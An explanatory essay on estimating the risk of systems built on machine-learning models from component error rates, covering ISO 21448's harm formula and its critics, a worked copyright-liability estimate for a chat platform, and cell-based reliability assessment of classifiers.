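# From a Component's Error Rate to the Risk of the System It Serves

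## What an error rate measures and what risk means

A machine-learning model's error rate is the share of test inputs for which it gives a wrong output. Developers measure it using inputs whose correct answers they know. Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad the harm would be. Engineers in aviation, automated driving and nuclear power have long had to work out the risk of a machine from tests of its parts, because they can test a part on its own but people are exposed to the risk of the whole machine. Companies that build products on language models now face the same problem, as do those that build agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using websites.

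Suppose that one model, with an error rate of 1%, serves two products (the figures are invented). A search assistant answers a million questions a day, so about 10,000 answers are wrong. If people act on one wrong answer in a hundred and lose 5 dollars on average when they do, the expected loss is 500 dollars a day. A refund tool decides a thousand claims a day and pays without further checks. About ten of its decisions are wrong, and at 80 dollars each they cost 800 dollars a day. If people instead act on five wrong search answers in a hundred, the search assistant costs 2,500 dollars a day and becomes the riskier product, even though the model is the same. Per use, the refund tool is still riskier, with an expected loss of 80 cents per decision compared with a quarter of a cent per search answer. The error rate is 1% in every case, so it cannot show which product is riskier.

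### The order of events from error to harm

Machine learning and safety engineering share several words but use them differently. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, set the meanings side by side. In machine learning, the risk of a model *g* is its average loss over all the inputs it could meet:

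$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}\,[L(g(X),Y)]$$

Here *X* is an input, *Y* its correct answer and *L* the loss function, a rule that scores how wrong an output is. If *L* is 1 for every wrong output and 0 for every right one, *R(g)* is the probability of a wrong output, and the error rate on a test set estimates it. Nothing in the formula refers to injury or lost money, whereas safety engineers define risk in terms of harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines it in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Engineers often compute it as expected harm per unit of use, such as injuries per million kilometres.

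The ISO standard also describes how harm occurs. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway. The table extends that example to a collision and shows the refund tool alongside it.

| Term | Meaning | Emergency braking | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A component gives a wrong output | The camera model labels a road sign as a car | The model labels an intact item as damaged |
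| Failure | A component or system does not do what it should | The braking system orders a stop on a clear road | The tool approves a refund that nobody owes |
| Hazardous behaviour | The whole system behaves in a way that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable | The car brakes hard at highway speed | The tool sends the money |
| Harm | Injury, loss or damage actually occurs | The car behind runs into it | The company cannot get the money back |
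| Severity | How much harm results | From a dented bumper to several deaths | The sum lost |
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with severity | Expected injuries per million kilometres | Expected loss per claim |

The first four rows follow the order of events, and the last two are measures. Any event in the sequence can occur without leading to the next. For example, if the car brakes when the road behind is empty, nobody gets hurt. ISO treats the hazardous behaviour as the source of the harm, with the traffic behind and the driver's inability to regain control as contributing factors.

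*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, and an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. Which word fits therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A wrong label from the camera model is a failure of the model, but inside the car it is only an error. A later check may catch it, or the car may never use that label. Many errors never reach the outside of the system, according to the paper.

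Avižienis and colleagues give two reference points for severity. A minor failure does harm roughly equal to the benefit of correct service. A catastrophic failure does harm that is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit, or too great to compare with it. By this measure, a wrong release date for a film is minor and a wrong dose of a medicine may not be, but a test set that includes both questions counts each wrong answer as one error.

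Harm can also occur without any error, as when a search assistant correctly explains how to open a neighbour's lock. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe once it does what it was intended to do, because safety analysis must also cover the harm a system does while working as specified.

### Why a rate needs a unit

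An error rate of 1% means an average of one error per hundred outputs. Harm accumulates over hours of driving or years of operation, and limits on it are usually stated in those units. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, from systems that act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Engineers measure failures per hour for flight control. For the shutdown system, they use the probability of failure per demand, since the hours when it isn't needed provide little evidence of its reliability.

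To get from a rate per demand to a rate per hour, one multiplies by the number of demands per hour:

$$\lambda = n \times p$$

Delseny and colleagues convert an error rate per obstacle into failures per hour for a car that has to recognise obstacles. They assume one obstacle a minute in the city and one an hour in the countryside. With an error rate of 10⁻³ per obstacle, the car fails 0.06 times an hour in the city and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, a 60-fold difference for the same model. The calculation also implicitly assumes that the model has only one chance to err per obstacle, although a camera takes many pictures of each, and that it recognises a pedestrian in a crowd as reliably as a lone tractor.

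Each further conversion adds its own assumptions. Suppose the refund tool needs four model outputs for every claim, and the 1% now applies to each output instead of the final decision.

| Unit | Calculation | Result | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Measured on a test set | 1% wrong | Inputs in use resemble the test inputs |
| Claim (one task) | 1 − 0.99⁴ | 3.9% spoiled | Errors are independent, and any one of them spoils the claim |
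| Hour | 1,000 × 0.0394 ÷ 24 | 1.6 spoiled claims | Claims arrive evenly around the clock |
| Year | 1,000 × 0.0394 × 365 | About 14,400 spoiled claims | Volume, model and mix of claims stay the same |

Independence matters less here than one might expect. If all four outputs tended to go wrong on the same difficult claims, the rate per claim would fall towards 1%, and it can never exceed 4%. Over tasks of hundreds of steps the same assumption makes a far larger difference. The assumption that nothing changes during the year is harder to defend. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, allow a constant failure rate only where both the software and the pattern of its use stay unchanged. Failures then follow a Poisson process, the usual model for events that occur at random moments at a steady average rate, and the probability of getting through a period *t* without a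 failure is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

At 1.6 spoiled claims an hour, the refund tool has about a 20% chance of running for an hour without a spoiled claim. Musa and Ackerman measure *t* in hours of processor time rather than calendar time, because software can fail only when it is running. A rate per calendar year implicitly includes a forecast of how much people will use the product.

Press coverage of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, turned one measured error rate into two very different counts of wrong answers. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 searches and found 91% of the overviews correct with Google's Gemini 3 model, up from 85% with Gemini 2, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google objected that the study has "serious holes". Chandler (2026), in *Google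 AI Overviews*, combined the 9% of wrong answers with 5 trillion searches a year to get about 225 billion wrong overviews a year. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour from the same study, or some 500 billion a year. TechSpot's figure requires a 10% error rate and an overview on every search, while Chandler's requires an overview on only about half of all searches. Both figures also apply an error rate from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, to everything people type into Google. Neither figure measures risk, because neither accounts for how many readers believed a wrong answer or what harm it did them.

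### Limits of use and frequency of use

Two concepts describe the conditions in which a system works. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions its builders specified for it. The term comes from automated driving, where ISO includes place, time, environment and conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its speed. A car's domain might be highways in daylight at speeds below 100 kilometres an hour. In software reliability, Musa and Ackerman define an *operational profile* as the inputs a program receives and their relative frequencies.

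Mathematically, the domain is a set and the profile is a probability distribution. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents and robots, defines the domain as a certified subset of all possible states of the world, and no safety guarantee holds outside that subset. In its example, a hospital robot can physically cross a crowded corridor, but hospital policy forbids it from doing so at certain hours. During those hours the corridor is outside the domain, regardless of how well the robot steers.

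A domain does not specify how often each situation inside it occurs. Suppose a car's domain covers both city and countryside. On Delseny and colleagues' figures, the failure rate is 60 times as high for an owner who drives only in the city as for one who drives only in the country, though both stay within the domain. Owners can also leave the domain, for instance by switching the system on in fog. The profile of actual use then includes conditions for which the builders made no promises and may have no error rate.

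The profile also helps with a disagreement about whether failure rates suit software. Khlaaf argues that they do not carry over from hardware, which fails at random (through radiation, for example), to software, which fails systematically because of design flaws. Delseny and colleagues hold that learned models have random errors as well as systematic ones, so their specifications should state an acceptable error rate, as a hardware part's would. Musa and Ackerman's approach resolves part of this disagreement, because a program that fails on exactly the same inputs every time can still have a failure rate if those inputs arrive at random. That rate depends on both the program and the profile. This does not answer Khlaaf's other objection, that knowing the rate does not lead anyone to the design flaw behind the failures.

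### Khlaaf's domain for general-purpose AI

A car's purpose suggests where to draw its limits, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Khlaaf considers such a model's risk impossible to evaluate because each of its countless applications brings its own risks. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf's paper, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023 and on a preprint server in June 2026, therefore proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems and a separate risk assessment for each intended application. The search assistant and the refund tool would each get their own assessment, even if the same model serves both.

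The proposed domain has five categories:

- application, i.e. the field of use, with 17 examples such as human health and law
- users and agents, including the people whose data the model processes and any human in the loop, who may have one of nine roles
- vector, the route by which a hazard arises, such as training data, source code or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
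- assets, such as data, money and computing power

Assessors choose an application and a level of detail, go through the categories in combination and record every hazard, with the event that triggers it and its possible effects. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data represent some groups poorly. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. The assessors give each hazard a severity class, from minor to catastrophic, and a frequency class, from improbable to frequent. The two classes form a risk index, which for the classifier is 2B, meaning critical severity and probable frequency. The assessors then add mitigations and recalculate the index, repeating both steps until they have removed all undesirable risk.

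The scheme's weak point is frequency. Khlaaf puts estimating likelihoods outside the paper's scope and calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, so assessors have to assign a frequency class without a method for choosing one. That class also describes the frequency of the hazard, whereas ISO defines risk using the probability of the harm, which may be much lower. Finally, several of the categories are not limits of use like those set for a car. A person's race or a company's money is something a system can affect, and a model does not leave its domain by encountering it. The scheme looks more useful as a checklist for finding hazards than as a boundary that a running system could detect.

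Proposals for agents come closer to defining a boundary. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines an agent's domain by use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure, among other things, and lists 52 candidate use cases. An agent should recognise a request outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) specifies an "operational envelope" that includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, safety properties that must always hold and regulatory constraints. For example, ordinary software can enforce a refund agent's 100-dollar payment limit. The company has to count separately how often customers claim 99 dollars, and that frequency belongs in the profile.

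### Working upward and downward

Analysts can work from errors to harm or in the opposite direction. To estimate harm from errors, they start with the error rate on a test set and adjust it to the operational profile, a step for which Delseny and colleagues saw no practical solution in 2021. They then trace the effects of the errors through the system and factor in exposure and severity to calculate expected harm. To set a limit on each component's errors, they start with an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm that someone with the authority to decide considers tolerable, and derive the limit from it. ISO gives the example of no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, a figure that analysts can take from traffic statistics. Delseny and colleagues cite the rule that large transport aircraft must not lose a highly critical function such as flight control at a rate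 above 10⁻⁹ per hour, a requirement that engineers pass down to the software.

Both directions depend on modelling how the component affects the system, and Zhao regards a rigorous method for doing so as an open research question. Where analysts can do this, they can compare the component's actual error rate with the rate allowed. For Delseny and colleagues, the size of the gap determines what designers should do. If the model's contribution to risk is far above the acceptable level, stricter engineering of the model will not help, and designers need a safeguard elsewhere in the system that does not depend on it. If the two are similar, the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults must together stay under the limit. Designers can disregard the model's contribution and apply existing software standards unchanged only if that contribution is far below the limit.

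## The steps from a failure to harm

When an emergency braking system stops a car on a clear highway, someone gets hurt only if another car is close behind, its driver fails to stop or swerve in time, and the collision is hard enough to injure people. Analysts who can estimate how often each of these happens can multiply the failure rate by those estimates to get the rate of harm. They can also divide a limit on harm by the same estimates to find how many failures the limit allows.

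An annex to ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard that the braking example came from, gives a formula for this. The standard covers hazards caused by limitations in the design of a driving function, while a separate standard covers faults in the electronics.

### The formula in ISO 21448

Annex C.2 starts from *A_H*, the highest tolerable rate of some harm *H*, and splits it into four factors:

$$A_H = R_{HB}\times P_{E|HB}\times P_{C|E}\times P_{S|C}$$

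- *R_HB* is the rate of hazardous behaviour, such as hard braking on a clear road, per hour of driving.
- *P_E|HB* is the probability of exposure, meaning that the behaviour happens in circumstances where it can cause harm. For hard braking, that means a car close behind.
- *P_C|E* is the probability that the people involved cannot control the situation, for example because the driver behind reacts too late.
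- *P_S|C* is the probability that the outcome has the severity to which the limit applies, such as a serious injury.

Since analysts usually start with the limit on harm, they solve the formula for *R_HB*. Suppose society tolerates 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour of driving, and each of the three probabilities is 0.1 (the figures are invented). Then

$$R_{HB}=\frac{10^{-7}}{0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1}=10^{-4}$$

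The car is allowed to brake without reason once in 10,000 hours, but to injure someone only once in 10 million hours. This thousandfold difference makes the method attractive, because engineers can check the first rate with far fewer test hours than the second. The difference depends heavily on the three probabilities, however. If each is really 0.2, a car that brakes without reason once in 10,000 hours causes 8 × 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, eight times the limit.

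Another example in the annex omits the three probabilities. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), it requires emergency braking systems to brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This amounts to setting all three probabilities to 1, as if every unjustified stop led to a crash. This cautious assumption means the manufacturer has to do more testing.

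### Three faults and a corrected bound

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues examined the standard line by line in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). (SOTIF is short for "safety of the intended functionality".) German approval rules accept compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment, but its binding clauses do not require anyone to quantify risk, and the formula appears only in the explanatory part. Putze and colleagues found three faults in the formula that they do not excuse as simplifications made for an example.

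The formula leaves out conditions. In a chain of events, each probability has to take account of everything that came before, so the product should read

$$R_{HB}\times P(E|HB)\times P(C|E,HB)\times P(S|C,E,HB)$$

The annex writes the last factor as the probability of a particular severity given only that nobody controlled the situation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that serious injury results from one in ten of all rear-end collisions but four in ten of those that follow hard braking at highway speed. An analyst who uses the general figure will allow hazardous braking four times as often as they should.

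The formula also covers only one route to the harm. A passenger can suffer the same injury because the car brakes without reason, fails to brake or drifts out of its lane. If ten such behaviours each reach the limit of 10⁻⁷, the total is 10⁻⁶. In their own model of the standard, Betschinske and colleagues apply the calculation to each hazardous behaviour separately. That works only if the limits for the behaviours add up to no more than the limit for the harm.

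Finally, the annex treats the three probabilities as "known from field data", as if they were the same for any car. Putze and colleagues object that the probabilities depend on the system. A car that plans its own route influences how often it meets a given situation, and a self-driving car may itself have to control an emergency that the standard leaves to the people involved. They cite a study by de Gelder and colleagues that estimated exposure from experienced human drivers following a prescribed route, whereas an automated car might choose other roads.

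Their correction adds up all the routes. Each route consists of a triggering condition *T*, which sets off the problem, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*, the moment when the hazard meets circumstances in which it can do harm. The probability of the harm *H* then has an upper bound:

$$P(H)\le\sum_{T,B,E}P(T)\,P(B|T)\,P(E|B,T)\,P(H|E,B,T)$$

When a limit applies to harm of a particular severity, analysts multiply each term by the probability that the harm has that severity, given that it occurs and given everything before it.

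Putze and colleagues illustrate the bound with sheets of ice on the roof of a truck. In the first route to harm, the car's sensors have a restricted view of the truck's roof, so the car does not increase its distance. If the ice then slides off, it may hit the car and injure the people inside. In the second route, the ice is already falling. The car swerves, as its engineers specified, but the manoeuvre is poor. A vehicle in the next lane is in the way, so the car's collision avoidance cuts the manoeuvre short and the ice hits the car. The table adds invented numbers to both routes.

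| Step | Car too close to the truck | Poor evasive manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Truck ahead carries ice: 10⁻³ per hour | Ice falls from truck ahead: 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Hazardous behaviour | Car keeps its usual distance: 0.5 | Car swerves badly: 0.2 |
| Hazardous event | Ice falls: 10⁻³ | Vehicle in the next lane blocks the way: 0.5 |
| Harm | Ice injures someone in the car: 0.1 | Ice injures someone in the car: 0.2 |
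| Product | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |

The sum is 7 × 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour, which is within a limit of 10⁻⁷. Suppose the manufacturer changes the route planner so that the car prefers highways and follows trucks twice as often. Both products double and the sum rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, above the limit, although the sensors and the evasive manoeuvre work as well as before.

The result is a bound because the routes can overlap. Ice may fall in front of a car that is too close and that also swerves badly, and the sum counts this case twice. If that makes the bound too loose, analysts can subtract the overlaps, but they then have more probabilities to estimate. Putze and colleagues leave methods for obtaining the probabilities to future research. They also state that the bound holds only if the harm occurs solely through routes someone has identified.

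### A copyright estimate for a language model

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) build the same kind of chain for a language model. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argue that a benchmark measures only one factor of the risk, the failure rate. Their worked example estimates how much a company running a medium-sized chat platform on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, should expect to pay each year because users trick the model into infringing copyright.

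$$\mathbb{E}[\text{liability}]=N\times P(J)\,P(C|J)\times P(F|J,C)\times P(E|F,C)\times \mathbb{E}[L|E,F,C]$$

*C* and *E* have new meanings here. *N* is the number of queries a year, and *J* is a query containing a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training. *C* is a request related to copyrighted material, *F* is a failure of the model to refuse, *E* is enforcement by the copyright owner, and *L* is the resulting loss. Yu and colleagues assign the factors the following values, and the running totals use their unrounded figures.

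- **Queries.** A thousand daily users with ten queries each, in line with published usage figures for ChatGPT, make about 3.65 million queries a year.
- **Relevant queries.** In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, 9,845 of 1,039,785 interactions contain well-known jailbreak wording. That is about 1%, or 36,500 queries a year on the platform.
- **Failures.** In HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, 0.6% of copyright requests succeeded when testers inserted them into jailbreak templates that people had used in practice. This gives 219 failures a year.
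- **Enforcement.** A research centre that tracks American federal courts counted 3,944 new copyright suits in a year. Lumen, a database of requests to remove online material, receives about 2 million notices a year, most of them about copyright. The ratio is 0.2%, which gives 0.44 lawsuits a year.
- **Loss.** At 31,591 dollars a lawsuit, a figure from American court awards, the expected liability is about 13,800 dollars a year.

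Yu and colleagues round most of the factors to the nearest power of ten and get about 10,000 dollars. They call the result an illustration of the method and encourage companies to use their own values.

The formula avoids the first fault that Putze and colleagues found, because it states nearly all the conditions, but the data do not always match those conditions. Yu and colleagues have no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they use the share of all jailbreaks, which probably makes the estimate too high. The enforcement ratio has a similar problem, because owners send notices only for infringements they have discovered, and they may never discover a song lyric in a private chat. The chance that one of the model's failures ends in court is therefore probably well below 0.2%.

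The estimate also includes only one route to harm. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a user may ask for the text of a paywalled article without any jailbreak, and those requests would need their own term. Some of the factors depend on the system. HarmBench's 0.6% describes the model under a fixed set of prompts, but a company might add a filter that blocks long quotations, or attract users who often ask for song lyrics.

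### The average award

An expected loss requires the arithmetic mean, the sum of all awards divided by their number. For their loss figure, Yu and colleagues instead averaged the logarithms of 202 awards and converted the result back into dollars, which gives very large awards much less weight. For two awards of 1,000 and 1,000,000 dollars, this method gives about 31,600 dollars, but a company that had to pay both would pay an average of 500,500 dollars per award, which is the arithmetic mean.

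Yu and colleagues say they chose the centre to represent typical conditions rather than a worst case. That choice would suit an estimate of a typical lawsuit, but the formula requires an expected loss, which has to include the rare large awards in proportion to their frequency.

How much difference this makes depends on how widely the awards vary. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the arithmetic mean exceeds the centre by a factor of

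$$e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. Yu and colleagues put the point two standard deviations above the centre at 2.9 million dollars, so *σ* is half the logarithm of 2,900,000 ÷ 31,591, or about 2.26. The factor is then about 13, the mean award about 406,000 dollars, and the expected liability about 178,000 dollars a year. Applied to the rounded estimate of 10,000 dollars, the same factor gives about 130,000.

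Real awards may not follow this curve. The figures come from Brady, Germano and Sprigman's *Dataset of Statutory Damages Awards in U.S. Copyright Cases (2009–2020)* (2025), which lists each award's total and its amount per infringed work. American law caps these damages at 150,000 dollars per work, so a figure of 2.9 million must refer to totals. One award in the dataset covered 10,017 works. Even at the ordinary minimum of 750 dollars per work, it would come to 7.5 million dollars. If it is among the 202 awards, it adds at least 37,000 dollars to the arithmetic mean of the totals, which may therefore depend heavily on this one case.

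If each lawsuit over the model's output concerned only one work, the amounts per work would be the better choice. *Statutory Damages* (Brady, Germano and Sprigman, 2022) reports a median of 5,874 dollars per work and a mean of 23,848. The table shows how each choice changes the estimate when the other factors stay the same.

| Loss per lawsuit | Amount | Expected liability a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median award per work | $5,874 | About $2,600 |
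| Mean award per work | $23,848 | About $10,400 |
| Centre of the logarithms of total awards | $31,591 | About $13,800 |
| Mean of total awards, if lognormal | About $406,000 | About $178,000 |

The original estimate of $10,000 is close to the correct expected loss for lawsuits over a single work, but only by coincidence. For lawsuits like those in the data, which often involve several works, the estimate is too low by roughly a factor of ten.

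Both versions also treat every lawsuit as if it ended in an award. Brady and colleagues found only 240 cases in more than 11 years in which a judge or jury awarded such damages on the merits, about 21 a year. They left out 2,701 default judgments, which courts give when the defendant does not respond. Awards are rare compared with the nearly 4,000 new suits a year, even if default judgments are included. Many of the other suits presumably end in settlements, whose cost the dataset does not record.

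### Accidents without a failed component

A more basic objection, which better data would not answer, is that an accident can happen when every component meets its specification. Its best-known advocate is the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who rejects the assumption that accidents will not occur if components do not fail in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). One of the book's replacement principles, reprinted in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, is that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A car that often fails to start is unreliable, but it injures nobody while parked in the garage. Software can do exactly what its requirements specify and still cause an accident, because the requirements are wrong or omit a situation that arises in use. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and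 colleagues (2015) find that two prominent theories of how organisations cause or prevent accidents also confuse reliability with safety.

The refund tool from the previous section can fail in this way when a customer reports a damaged item once by email and once through the website. The model correctly recognises the damage both times, and the payment software correctly pays both approved claims. The company loses the price of the item, although neither component made an error. The model's error rate on such claims is zero, so an analyst who multiplies it by exposure and severity will get an expected loss of zero.

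Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related argument about language models in *AI safety is not a model property*. They hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context of its use. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails to lure people to a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. In terms of the formulas above, a tester cannot measure the failure rate on such emails, because the text does not show which ones are failures.

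However, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to other kinds of failure. They make an exception for the output of memorised copyrighted text, which is a problem whatever the user does with it. An analyst can therefore learn something from a failure rate measured on the model alone in the example that Yu and colleagues chose, but a similar calculation for phishing would lack its first factor.

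Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. This is a sensible point about where to put safeguards, but it doesn't explain how to calculate the risk that remains.

Yu and colleagues defend probabilistic risk assessment for AI against a version of Leveson's objection, that failures emerge from interactions between people and technology. They reply that nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty. Engineers in those industries know that their probabilities are incomplete, and use them alongside safety margins and qualitative analysis to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. This defence is only partly convincing, because Leveson's criticism was never specific to AI and applies to those industries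 too. But the reply does describe a reasonable use for the probabilities once someone has worked out what can go wrong.

The order of work therefore matters, and ISO 21448 has the right one. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise the standard, engineers first specify the function and then look for hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, including behaviour outside its operational design domain. They drop a behaviour only if each hazard it could create is generally controllable or harmless. They set a tolerable rate of harm and search for the design limits and triggering conditions behind each behaviour only after these steps. The rate in the standard's formula is thus the rate of hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, whatever the cause. In the ice example, the bound includes the injury even though the car swerves exactly as specified. Leveson's objection is much weaker against this calculation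 than against one that starts from a model's error rate.

Zhao likewise accepts that safety is a property of systems, but thinks error rates measured on a model can support claims about a system if analysts start with the system. They should first determine which system failures matter and how the system is built, then define a model error so that it corresponds to one of those failures, and test the model on inputs like those it will receive in use.

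No analysis will find every route to harm, and a route that nobody has found is missing from the sum, however common it is. But *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) argues that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents without predicting each scenario, for instance with plugs that fit only the right socket. They can also limit the consequences without knowing every cause, for instance by putting lifeboats on a ship. For the refund tool, a rule that the company pays only once per item would prevent the double payment described above and any other, whatever the route. If the company would rather accept some double payments than build the rule, it can count how many customers file the same claim twice and add a term for them to its estimate.

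## Weighting failures by how often each context occurs

The failure rate in each of these chains is an average over many kinds of input. A refund tool may rarely misjudge a photo of a broken cup but often go wrong when a customer sends back two items out of five. Its failure rate in use therefore depends on how common each kind of claim is.

Suppose an analyst sorts the inputs into contexts so that every input belongs to exactly one. Context *i* accounts for a share *p_i* of use, and the system fails on a fraction *λ_i* of the inputs in it. Multiplying the two gives the probability that a random input belongs to that context and makes the system fail. Adding up the contexts gives the failure rate in use:

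$$\lambda=\sum_i p_i\lambda_i$$

The shares are a coarse version of the operational profile. The table applies the formula to a refund tool that made 10 errors on a test set of 1,000 claims, and to two shops that use it. All figures are invented.

| Kind of claim | Failure rate | Share of test set | Share at shop A | Share at shop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One damaged item | 0.25% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
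| Missing parcel | 2% | 15% | 30% | 4% |
| Partial return | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| **Failure rate over all claims** | | **1.0%** | **2.7%** | **0.4%** |

The tool fails more than six times as often at shop A as at shop B, and the test result is wrong for both. If *t_i* is the share of context *i* in the test set, the error is

$$\lambda_{\text{use}}-\lambda_{\text{test}}=\sum_i (p_i-t_i)\,\lambda_i$$

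This is zero if the shares match, or if the system fails equally often in every context.

Shop A can correct the figure without a new test, but the correction rests on little evidence. The test set contained only 50 partial returns, and the tool got five of them wrong. Those five errors account for 2 of the 2.7 percentage points in shop A's estimate. With three errors, the estimate would be 1.9%, and with eight it would be 3.9%. A test set that others will reweight therefore needs plenty of examples from contexts that may be common elsewhere.

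The formula also assumes that the test inputs within each context resemble the inputs the component receives in use. Using narrower contexts makes this assumption safer but leaves fewer test examples in each.

### A reliability model built from small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the inputs of a classifier into thousands of tiny contexts, which they call cells. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to robots. Both papers estimate the probability of misclassification per random input:

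$$\lambda=\int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

*I(x)* is 1 if the model misclassifies input *x* and 0 otherwise, and *Op(x)* is the operational profile, here a probability density over all possible inputs. Grouping the inputs into cells turns the integral into the weighted sum above.

The running example is a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps.

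1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** Inputs from different classes tend to lie at least some minimum distance apart, so a small enough cell should contain only one class. Zhao and colleagues estimate this distance from the data and get a grid of 250 by 250 cells.
2. **Estimate each cell's share of use.** They use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill over every observed input and adds up the hills. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives *p_i*.
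3. **Estimate each cell's failure rate.** They draw random inputs from the cell and count how many the model misclassifies. The correct label comes from labelled data in the cell. If there are none, they use the label that the model itself predicts most often there. If a cell contains data from both classes, they assume that the model always fails in it.
4. **Combine the cells.** The estimates of *p_i* and *λ_i* are uncertain, so the sum has a variance as well as a mean. If all the estimates are independent, the variance is

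$$V[\lambda]=\sum_i \left(E[\lambda_i]^2\,V[p_i]+E[p_i]^2\,V[\lambda_i]+V[\lambda_i]\,V[p_i]\right)$$

The mean plus 1.96 standard deviations gives an upper bound with 97.5% confidence. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is hard to justify and adopt it mainly to keep the mathematics tractable.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three artificial datasets and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object).

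| Dataset | Test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by profile | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% | None given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | None given |

Weighting can raise or lower the estimated failure rate. In the Siemens example, the model fails mostly near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common, so weighting raises the rate by almost two thirds. For MNIST, weighting cuts the rate to about a third, because the model does better on common inputs. CIFAR-10 has a nearly flat profile, so weighting hardly changes the rate.

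The upper bounds look too low. They follow from the formula only if the numbers the paper lists as variances are really standard deviations. If those numbers are variances, the bound for the Siemens example is 0.88% instead of 0.49%.

The gap between test error and the weighted estimates is a bigger worry. When a test set follows the operational profile, its error rate estimates the same probability as the cell method, so the two should roughly agree, but on the sparse dataset they differ almost tenfold. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell failure rates to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the output. Another likely cause is the vote in empty cells. If a model is wrong on 90% of the inputs in such a cell, the vote picks the wrong label and the method records a failure rate of 10%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails in regions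 where a model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

### Robots and the number of cells

Dong and colleagues applied the later version to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. For each task, they trained one model in the usual way and another on images altered to cause errors, a method called adversarial training. Adversarial training made the underwater vehicle's model more reliable. On the wheeled robot, it lowered a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81. The reliability estimates suggested that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness, which a test of robustness alone would not have shown.

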